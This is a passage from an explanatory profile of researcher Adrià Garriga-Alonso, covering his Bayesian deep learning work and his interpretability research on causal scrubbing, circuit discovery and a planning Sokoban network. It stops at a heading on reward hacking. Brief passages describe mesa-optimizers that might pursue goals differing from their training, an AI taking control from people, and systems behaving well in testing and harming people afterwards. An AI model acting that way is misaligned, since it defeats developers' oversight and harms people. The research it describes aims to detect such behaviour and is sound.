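# Adrià Garriga-Alonso: research career from Bayesian deep learning to AI interpretability and independent work

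## Cambridge and Bayesian neural networks, to 2021

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is a machine learning researcher who has worked on Bayesian neural networks and, later, on interpretability and alignment. He completed his doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge in December 2021 and worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2022. FAR.AI, also an AI safety organisation, lists papers of his from July 2023 to December 2025. He quit FAR.AI in December 2025, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, and FAR.AI's staff page, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, refers to him in the past tense. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, now describes him as independent on its page about him.

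A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic. They start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. An activation is an intermediate number the network computes for a particular input, so activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

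Nobody picks a neural network's weights by hand, and reading them does not explain why the network behaves as it does. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, by examining its internals. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The two fields overlap because a system can do well in tests for the wrong reasons, and examining its internals is one way to detect this.

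Garriga-Alonso took a BSc in computer science at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and an MSc in the same subject at Oxford, according to his student profile at the University of Cambridge. Carl Edward Rasmussen, co-author of a well-known textbook on Gaussian processes, supervised his PhD. Its topic seems to have changed along the way. His profile gives his subject as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the British research funder lists four of his papers under a studentship called *Data-efficient Reinforcement Learning*, but none of them is on that topic. His thesis, *Priors in finite and infinite Bayesian convolutional neural networks*, is dated 1 December 2021.

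Garriga-Alonso worked repeatedly with three co-authors. Laurence Aitchison co-wrote both of the papers below. Mark van der Wilk, then at Imperial College London, co-wrote the second and a related paper about correlated weights. Vincent Fortuin of ETH Zürich was joint first author with him on the second paper, and they also wrote a paper on sampling methods.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

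Ordinary training produces a single setting of a neural network's weights, although many other settings would fit the training examples equally well and give different predictions on new inputs. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over weights. The researcher chooses a prior, which is the distribution assumed before seeing any data, updates it with the data to get a posterior, and averages the predictions over the posterior. In principle, this gives accurate estimates of uncertainty. Choosing the prior is difficult because hardly anyone has beliefs about individual weights. People have beliefs about functions, such as that a slightly shifted "7" is still a "7", and it is not obvious which functions a given prior over weights makes more likely.

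Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, answered that question for very wide convolutional networks, which people use on images. Radford Neal had shown in the 1990s that a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions defined by a mean and a kernel. The kernel sets how similar the outputs for two inputs should be. Others had extended this result to deep networks, but only to fully connected ones, which don't use the layout of an image.

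A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid with one activation per position. Each activation in the next layer is a bias plus a weighted sum of the activations in a small patch around the same position, across all channels in the layer below. Suppose every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the number of channels, so that the sums stay the same size.

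For a fixed image, the first layer's activations are then exactly Gaussian, because they are sums of Gaussian weights times fixed pixel values. The channels are independent because each has its own filter. An activation in the second layer adds up one contribution per channel. Each contribution has passed through a nonlinear function and is no longer Gaussian, but the contributions are independent and identically distributed, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of channels grows. The second layer's channels are also independent, because zero-mean weights leave them uncorrelated, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. The same argument therefore applies to each later layer, up to the output. It also works for any finite set of images at once, so the result is a Gaussian process. This version of the argument lets the layers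 grow one at a time. An appendix covers the harder case, where all of them grow together.

The mean is zero, so everything sits in the kernel, which the authors compute in the order of the layers:

1. For two images, multiply the pixels at matching positions, add up over each patch, scale by the weight variance and add the bias variance. This gives the covariance of the first activations at each position.
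2. Work out the expected product of the two activations after the nonlinearity.
3. Add those expected products over each patch, scale, and add the bias variance again. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one number remains.

Step 2 has a closed form for the common nonlinearity called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the two activations have variance 1 and correlation r, the expected product is

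(1/2π) · (√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)).

At r = 0.5, the square root is 0.866 and the second term is 1.047, which gives about 0.304. An input paired with itself (r = 1) gives 0.5. Dividing 0.304 by 0.5 gives a similarity of about 0.61, up from 0.5. The published formula has 1/π in place of 1/2π, which changes the scale but not this ratio. Ignoring biases and neighbouring pixels, a second layer raises the similarity to about 0.68. With enough layers, the similarity of every pair of inputs approaches 1, and the kernel no longer distinguishes between them.

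Because the weights within a filter are independent, the calculation needs only the covariances between matching positions in two images, rather than between every pair of positions. Each pair of images therefore takes about as much computation as running the network once with a single filter per layer. Garriga-Alonso later explained in his thesis that independent weights also make the limiting process lose translation equivariance, the property that a shifted input gives a correspondingly shifted response. He and van der Wilk found that correlating neighbouring weights in the prior prevents this loss.

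On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the kernel of a 32-layer residual network (a ResNet, in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers) misclassified 0.84% of the 10,000 test images, using 50,000 training images and no gradient descent. The best earlier Gaussian process method with comparably few parameters had an error rate of 1.17%, and an ordinary trained ResNet had one of 0.41%. Garriga-Alonso and his co-authors also sampled 10,000 random ResNets of finite width and found a good match with the theory at around 100 channels, which is within the range used in practice.

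In the thesis, Garriga-Alonso took the result as a sign that the architecture accounts for more of the knowledge, and the learned features for less, than people had thought. That is a fair reading for MNIST, but MNIST is an easy benchmark, and the trained network's better performance is what would be expected from learning features.

### What trained weights look like

The theory assumed the usual prior, an isotropic Gaussian, in which every weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) asked whether this was a good choice. They trained ordinary networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of correcting the weights in small steps, and examined the resulting weights.

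The weights of fully connected networks had heavy tails, with far more very large values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to have similar values. A 20-layer ResNet showed both patterns, with heavier tails in its early layers and stronger correlations in its later ones.

The authors then built these patterns into priors. They tried the Laplace and Student-t distributions for heavy tails. For the correlations, they used a Gaussian in which the correlation between two weights of a filter falls off as exp(−d), where d is their distance in pixels. In a 3×3 filter, the correlation is about 0.37 for direct neighbours and 0.06 for opposite corners.

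Besides accuracy, they tracked an anomaly called the cold posterior effect. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels given the weights. Raising that product to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature", gives the true posterior at T = 1 and a cold posterior at lower T. A cold posterior is more concentrated around the best-fitting weights; at T = 0.1, each example counts as if it had appeared ten times. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling works, T = 1 should be best. In 2020 Florian Wenzel, who also worked on the priors paper, and colleagues had drawn attention to the fact that colder is often better, which means that something in the model or the sampling is wrong.

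Results differed by architecture:

| Network and data | Prior that predicted best | Cold posterior effect with that prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected; MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing) | Heavy-tailed, in nearly all cases | Gone, or reversed |
| Small convolutional; the same data | Correlated Gaussian, by a small margin | Largely unchanged |
| 20-layer ResNet; CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | Correlated Gaussian, mostly at low temperatures | Somewhat larger |

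The benefits of heavy-tailed priors did not carry over to the convolutional networks, where they removed the cold posterior effect by making predictions worse at low temperatures. Better accuracy also did not always come with better uncertainty estimates. On MNIST, the heavy-tailed priors gave fully connected networks worse calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy). In the ResNet, the cold posterior effect almost vanished when altered copies of the images were no longer added to the training set. This suggests that the effect comes from the likelihood, which counts each copy as new evidence, rather than from the prior.

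*BNNpriors* (2021), a paper on the study's software, describes the work as the first observation that a badly chosen prior can cause the effect. The more cautious account in Garriga Alonso's thesis fits the table better. It states that heavy tails "somewhat reduce" the effect in fully connected networks, that correlated priors do not reduce it at all, and that the remaining error is unlikely to lie entirely in the prior.

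Adlam, Snoek and Smith had already offered one rival explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020). They argued that the usual priors assume far noisier labels than benchmarks like MNIST contain, so cooling the posterior merely corrects for excess uncertainty. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists several such partial explanations and describes the effect as still not completely explained. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* continued research on it in 2024. Both of Garriga-Alonso's papers are now best read as history. The first is part of the theory of infinitely wide networks, and the second narrowed the question of what causes the cold posterior effect, which remained open.

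### An early interest in safety

Garriga-Alonso was interested in AI safety before his first job in the field. His Cambridge profile lists "the value alignment problem" among his interests, next to Bayesian machine learning and missing data. In 2019 he helped organise a workshop on AI safety at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The call for papers, *SafeML2019* (2019), lists eight organisers, four of them from DeepMind. According to the conference's record of the day, Garriga-Alonso gave the opening remarks.

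The organisers sorted safety problems into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (keeping it working under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Specification included reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task, and assurance included interpretability. One aim was to bring together researchers working on faults in current systems and those concerned about far more capable future ones. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) counted about 100 attendees and 35 accepted papers. Only five of the papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. She also wrote that the panels' main conclusion about overlaps was that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem. Garriga-Alonso moved into interpretability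 after his doctorate, though there is no evidence that the workshop influenced that choice.

### Second thoughts about Bayes

In May 2022 Garriga-Alonso posted an essay on the No Free Lunch theorems to LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is much discussed. He proved a simple version in which a learner must sort inputs into two classes, and every possible sorting rule is equally likely. Each input's class is then like a separate coin flip. Knowing the classes of some inputs doesn't help predict the others, so any algorithm is wrong half the time on inputs it has not seen.

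Real problems are far more regular than that, and learning works because algorithms exploit this regularity. He concluded that any explanation of why a method learns is incomplete unless it refers to the kind of problem being solved. For example, the fact that neural networks can approximate any function does not explain their success. He applied the same reasoning to alignment, arguing that no algorithm can provably extrapolate human values from data without assumptions about what those values are like. He added that this does not make the task hopeless, since the same is true of recognising images.

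A Bayesian states such assumptions in the prior, so the essay is compatible with his thesis. By October 2023 he had turned against the Bayesian approach. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* (2023), a written dialogue, he defended frequentism, by which he meant studying what the algorithms people actually run can guarantee. He argued that Bayesian machine learning needs far more computation than mainstream machine learning for equal or worse results, and that its practitioners tend to keep the theory when experiments contradict it. In a footnote, he wrote that he had made this mistake himself, both six and three years earlier.

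He based his criticism partly on his own research. He wrote in the comments that one might learn a function the Bayesian way by putting a prior on the weights of a neural network. But making the network infinitely wide removes its internal features, and making it infinitely deep removes the dependence on the input. He wrote of the standard Gaussian prior on the weights, "Our best evidence says that this sucks." Getting such a prior to work takes so many choices made by trial and error that little of the original principle is left.

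His partner in the dialogue agreed that Bayesian methods had disappointed but did not accept trial and error as the alternative. The partner argued that an algorithm could behave well throughout testing and harm people afterwards, so one needs either a theory that rules out such algorithms or a way to inspect their internals. Garriga-Alonso accepted this, and the two agreed on a joint statement that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited, and that the field needs ways of thinking that describe real algorithms and still give guidance.

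Radford Neal, whose theorem the 2018 paper had extended, replied in the comments. He conceded that it is very hard to approximate Bayesian inference closely for large image and language models, but maintained that Bayesian methods work better in practice on many small and medium problems. He attributed the missing features to the choice of prior. If the weights have infinite variance, as he had recommended thirty years earlier, single units in an infinitely wide network can still represent features. The heavy-tailed priors of 2021 are a similar choice for networks of finite width, and they helped the fully connected networks but not the convolutional ones.

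## Redwood Research and the search for circuits, 2022 to 2024

Garriga-Alonso's work on interpretability began at Redwood Research, though the exact dates are uncertain. FAR.AI's page about him, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, places Redwood between Cambridge and FAR.AI but gives no years. In December 2022 he and seven co-authors published Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a method for testing explanations of neural networks. He had left Redwood by late 2023. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists FAR AI as his employer and notes that part of the work took place at Redwood.

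His co-authors on causal scrubbing were Lawrence Chan, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Ryan Greenblatt, Jenny Nitishinskaya, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas. They listed themselves alphabetically, so the order does not show who did what.

Garriga-Alonso wrote on his page at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, that he was interested in interpretability because he wanted to know whether and how neural networks acquire goals. He argued that an AI that took control from people would probably have to think explicitly about its goals, so researchers who could find those goals inside the network might be able to change them. He also thought the world would probably be safer if networks turned out to have no clear goals.

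### Circuits and ablation

Language models are transformers, a type of network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes it in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In most transformers, each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Researchers can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and a connection wherever the output of one feeds into another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour.

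A well-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary handed the milk to", it predicts "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues, including Shlegeris, traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification (IOI), to a circuit of attention heads.

Researchers check such claims by ablation, which means replacing an activation with another value to see how much the output depends on it. Ablating a component that plays no part in a behaviour should not harm that behaviour, but the result can depend on the replacement value. Many researchers had used zero or the component's average activation. Redwood Research argued for using the component's activation on a different, randomly chosen input. The network may never produce a zero or average activation in normal operation, so it may fail because the value is unusual,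 even if the component held no useful information. An activation from another input is a normal value but carries no information about the current input.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood's team wanted one test that would give a numerical score to almost any explanation of a network's behaviour. The researcher has to state the explanation precisely, as a simple graph of the supposed calculation, and specify which part of the network carries out each step.

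In the team's toy example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C is irrelevant. A test on the input (5, 6, 7) could go like this:

1. Start at the output. The correct answer is "true", so by the hypothesis D's activation could just as well come from any other input with the answer "true". Pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
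2. Go back to the components that feed D. For (8, 0, 4), A's answer should be "true" and B's "false". Pick a random input that agrees for each of them, say (9, 1, 2) for A and (4, 2, 6) for B.
3. Take everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis from further random inputs. This includes C, and also the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.
4. Compute the network's output from this patchwork and record the loss, a measure of error. Repeat many times and take the average.

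If the hypothesis is right, the patchwork preserves everything the network uses, and the loss should hardly change. If the network also relies on something the hypothesis leaves out, the swaps will destroy it and the loss will rise.

The team reported the result as a percentage of performance recovered:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when its outputs are randomly paired with the wrong labels. In an invented example where L_random is 4.0, L_model is 2.0 and L_scrubbed is 2.5, the hypothesis recovers 1.5/2.0, or 75%.

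The team tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and never closes a bracket that isn't open. The team hypothesized that two attention heads check that the numbers match and that the string starts with an opening bracket, while another head checks the nesting. When the researchers added detail about where the two counting heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. It recovered 84% with that detail for the nesting head instead, and 72% with it for all three heads. More detail permits more swaps (the full version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run), which gives a hypothesis more ways to fail. The team concluded that its account was reasonably accurate but wrong or incomplete in some respects.

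The usual account of induction heads did worse at first. These are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Durs", they make "ley" more likely. In this account, a head in an earlier layer labels each token with the token before it, and the induction head then finds a label that matches the current token and predicts the token carrying that label. Redwood tested this on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using web text in which induction was likely to help, and the account recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let it use more information about the current position, and treat three heads in the first layer as a special case.

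### What a high score leaves open

A false hypothesis can also get a high score, and the original post describes several ways this could happen. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. A network may also have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead. On examples where the rule works, these components only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can score higher than it should.

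*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023) added more cases in which causal scrubbing accepts a flawed explanation. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had developed separately, makes matching changes in the network and in the explanation, then checks whether the two still agree. Causal scrubbing changes only the network, and it only makes swaps that leave every value in the explanation the same. As a result, if the explanation is that every component passes on the whole input, all information counts as important, no swap is allowed, and this empty explanation gets a perfect score. Causal scrubbing also accepts invented mechanisms as long as they don't affect the output. And because it compares average results, errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

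Making many swaps at once does catch some mistakes that single swaps miss. In an example from the same comparison, five identical components each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the majority decides. Under a false explanation, two check only for "at least 5", two check only for "at most 10", and one checks for both. This explanation passes every test that changes one component at a time.

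Causal scrubbing can test this explanation with 1, 7 and 18 as the possible inputs. The network should output "true" only for 7, so its average output is 1/3. When the input is 7, a component that supposedly checks only for "at least 5" may get its activation from 18 instead, and one that supposedly checks only for "at most 10" may get it from 1. Each of these four components therefore outputs "true" only half the time. The fifth always outputs "true", so the majority is "true" if at least two of the other four are, which happens with probability 11/16. The average output drops from 0.33 to 0.23, which shows that the explanation is false. The method's drawback is that the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

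*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes causal scrubbing in a general theory of such methods. In a later review posted under the original article, Shlegeris wrote that the project's core contribution was negative results, and that Redwood abandoned interpretability a few months after it. He thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network, and that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had been useful on small models, where an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

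The percentages were also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the authors admitted in the comments to being unsure what they meant. A score around 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but it was unclear whether a much lower score meant the explanation was nearly good enough or useless. Garriga-Alonso continued to work on interpretability after Redwood stopped.

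### Automating the search

Causal scrubbing tests an existing explanation, whereas Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm in the 2023 paper, searches for a circuit. A co-author later wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired it. Arthur Conmy, then independent, was the first author, followed by Augustine Mavor-Parker and Aengus Lynch of University College London, Stefan Heimersheim of Cambridge, and Garriga-Alonso. Redwood supported the work through a research programme called REMIX.

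Conmy and colleagues noticed that people who found circuits by hand tended to follow the same steps. They chose a behaviour and prompts that produce it, decided which units to treat as nodes, and then removed connections until only the necessary ones were left, a step that ACDC automates.

Take the "greater-than" behaviour of GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with 18 or a higher number, as it should. ACDC also needs prompts that don't call for this behaviour. Here, the starting year ends in 01, which rules out hardly any continuation. The algorithm runs as follows:

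1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store all its activations.
2. Start at the output with the full graph. Take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the stored activation from the altered prompt.
3. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
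4. Do the same for the other connections into that node, then move back through the remaining nodes to the input.

In a hypothetical example with a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would remove a connection if doing so raised the divergence from 0.200 to 0.204, but keep it if doing so raised the divergence to 0.230. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Each removal changes the starting point for the next test, so the order in which connections are tested can affect the result, as it did in one of the experiments.

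On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, or 0.2%. Human researchers had already found all 68, which covered all five types of component in their circuit. By that standard, none of the connections were spurious, but ACDC may have missed others that matter.

Other tasks gave less consistent results. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, ACDC did better than two methods adapted from network pruning, but its performance depended heavily on the altered prompts and the measure of success. It tended to miss components that work against the right answer. On two tiny networks built to run a known program, it did badly when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, the kind of ablation Redwood had argued against.

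Another problem was that the evaluation mostly compared ACDC's results with circuits that people had found by hand, which could also be wrong. The IOI circuit alone had 1,041 connections, some of which may not have belonged there.

### Testing circuits against a known answer

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *InterpBench* by training networks to contain a circuit they had chosen. Garriga-Alonso proposed the idea, advised the team and edited the final paper. Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and Thomas Kwa carried out the project at MATS, with him as their mentor.

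A tool called Tracr could already turn a small program directly into a transformer. Most of the weights and activations in such a transformer are zero, however, so it looks nothing like a network that has learned from data. The InterpBench team used these programs as a blueprint and trained new transformers to meet three requirements:

- The network gives the right answer.
- If researchers replace the activation of a component in the circuit with its activation on another input, the output changes as it would in the blueprint.
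- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output stays the same.

The last requirement was new. Without it, a network could satisfy the other two and still do part of the calculation outside the intended circuit. When the team trained networks without this requirement, components outside the circuit did affect the answer.

The finished collection has 86 networks, of which 85 implement small programs and one performs a simplified version of IOI. The main comparison used 16 of the small programs and scored each method on how well it separated the connections in the true circuit from the rest. ACDC beat subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. The earlier ACDC paper had found no clear winner between the two.

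Edge attribution patching did poorly. It is faster than ACDC because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, whereas ACDC tests each one separately. A refined version using integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

ACDC's lead over the weaker methods may partly reflect how the team made the networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it met the requirements perfectly. This puts methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The networks are also tiny and perform only one task each. The team regards the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large language models. That argument is weaker for gradient-based methods, which may fail on the benchmark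 because of the small gradients. Components outside the circuits also had an effect when the researchers set activations to zero, so the circuits are not perfectly clean.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. An average score can hide inputs on which the two disagree completely. They tested the IOI and greater-than circuits and one for docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside their code. According to the summary on FAR.AI's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* page, the IOI and docstring circuits failed to match the full model even on benign inputs.

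Circuits can also include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), which Garriga-Alonso co-wrote, introduced statistical tests for published circuits. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The docstring circuit passed the test for unnecessary parts. This result and its failure in the adversarial evaluation suggest that its main fault was missing parts.

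Researchers now have many alternatives to ACDC. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding, evaluating and using circuits, cites several refinements of attribution patching. It also cites InterpBench, a newer benchmark called MIB, and a paper that found common measures of circuit quality to be unreliable. Some researchers have also replaced whole attention heads in the graph with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into directions meant to represent single concepts.

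Most of these methods start from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to remove connections from a network's graph. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find circuits for new ones without a fresh search. Its reward depends on how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the network's output under ablation, so the old doubts about what such a score proves also apply here.

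## FAR.AI: a network that learned to plan, and work with junior researchers, 2023 to 2025

Garriga-Alonso had joined FAR.AI by late 2023 and stayed until December 2025. FAR.AI's page about him describes his work there as "understanding what learned optimizers want". A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a network that has learned during training to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 and warned that this goal might differ from the one the developers trained for. Such a network could do well in training and then pursue its own goal when the two conflict.

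To study this, Garriga-Alonso needed a network that plausibly pursued a goal and was small enough to analyze in detail. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues had described a candidate that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning. It had 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small.

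### Reading the plan

For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 board. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in search procedure or model of how moves change the board.

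The network has three convolutional layers and runs them three times before each move. It is recurrent, so it carries activations from one move to the next and can keep working on the same plan. Each layer has 32 channels, each laid out like the board.

The team looked for a plan by training a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations at one square. The probe predicted which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

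A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activations. If h is the list of activations at a square and p holds the probe's weights for a new direction, the edit is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level α. The network then followed the new direction in 49% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, the figure rose to 82.5%. A similar probe for the player's own movements reached only 21% by that standard. The plan that drives the network therefore seems to be mainly about the boxes.

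### Pacing and larger puzzles

The network sometimes walks the player round in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs points. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. They argued that the network paces to gain time for planning:

- On hard levels, plans were worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other games, and then improved about 60% faster per step.
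- When the team made the player wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early cycles disappeared.
- When the team trained versions that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, those versions replaced much of their pacing with standing still.

A few cycles may still be accidents. The extra time seems to help by preventing greedy moves. On levels that the network solved only with a six-step wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

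The team also tested the network on larger boards. Its final part, which turns the grids into a move, accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced that part with a small probe and left the rest unchanged. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original size. That is a modest success rate, but the network had not been trained on boards that large, so it had learned more than a collection of familiar positions.

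### Signs of search in both directions

Garriga-Alonso also co-wrote *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a separate study led from Cambridge. The researchers trained another network of the same design and read its plans with similar probes, whose layout the FAR.AI team adapted. Plans seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and to change when a route turned out to be blocked. The researchers compared this to bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

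Their causal test used two sets of 200 handcrafted levels. Each level had a short and a long route, for walking in one set and for pushing a box in the other. Edits to the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts when walking and 80.6% when pushing a box. Edits with random probes did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

Differences between the tests may explain why the first result seems inconsistent with the FAR.AI team's weak result for player movements. Bush and colleagues used simple levels and blocked the whole short route at every step. The FAR.AI team used hard levels and changed only the current square, so the rest of the network's plan could conflict with the edit.

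The two teams also differed on search. Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans by their predicted value. The Cambridge paper's evidence for search came mostly from pictures of plans in individual levels. Neither paper had shown how the weights produce a plan.

### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the FAR.AI network and found that they could read its plan directly from single channels, without a probe. In a "box-down" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed down. They call these path channels and count 59 of them among the network's 96 channels. Some track boxes, some track the player, and others combine several directions.

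To check the classification, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network extends its plan through the filters, or kernels, of its convolutional layers. A forward kernel extends a path one square in the direction of the push, and a backward kernel extends it one square the other way. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's so that the path can turn a corner.

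Take a 3×3 part of a board with a box on A1 and a target on C3. The arrows show which path channels become active on each square:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box: ↓ and → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↓ | | ↓ |
| **3** | → | → | target |

In simplified form, the network plans as follows:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets start the paths. The box on A1 can go down or right, so both channels become active there. A box can reach C3 by moving right from B3 or down from C2, so those two squares get arrows as well.
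2. Forward kernels extend the paths from the box to A2 and B1. Backward kernels extend the paths from the target to A3 and C1.
3. The ends meet. A box pushed down from A1 and A2 lands on A3, where the arrows lead right to the target. The route along the top is also complete. Negative activations at the target stop the paths from running past it.
4. On A1, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other. The weights slightly favour "down", so the lower route wins.
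5. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it. The player's channels therefore copy the downward arrows one square higher and add a path to that position. Other channels then pick out the player's next move.

If there were a wall on B3, negative activation would spread back from it and weaken the lower route, leaving the upper one. The researchers saw this kind of backtracking on a 20×20 level. When they forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

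They also used the explanation to improve the network. On very large boards, long paths tended to fade before they were complete. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level, which is good evidence that their explanation of these weights is correct.

### What remains unexplained

The authors say they "partially" reverse-engineered the network, and they could not interpret 21 of its channels. Most of the analysis concerns a single trained network, although they found the same main mechanisms in four others. They largely ignored one of the network's memory stores, the cell state, even though replacing it with its average value at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%. Their account explains how the network usually builds a plan, but is too incomplete to predict every move.

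The paper also claims to settle whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, presenting this network as an example. Activations in the path channels work somewhat like estimates of how good each push is. Targets spread positive values, obstacles spread negative ones, and the network takes the path with the strongest activations. These values differ slightly from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points per step, because the activations do not fall as a route gets longer. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because the two ends of that route meet first.

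Whether this counts as having a goal depends on how much weight one gives to the resemblance between the activations and a normal value function, and Taufeeque and colleagues list several ways the two differ. The goal they describe is also essentially the one used in training, getting boxes onto targets. Researchers can use the network to practise finding a goal, but it is not an example of the dangerous case, in which a network has learned a different goal from the one it was trained on.

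### When a penalty fails to stop reward hacking

Garriga-Alonso also mentored junior researchers while at FAR.AI, and an older MATS page, *AI Interpretability*, lists him as a mentor. Two of the three papers below came out of MATS, which lists Satvik Golechha and David Chanin as the fellows who worked on them. Thomas Kwa had worked with Garriga-Alonso on InterpBench at MATS, but their paper on reward hacking lists Kwa as independent and at FAR Labs, FAR.AI's shared office.

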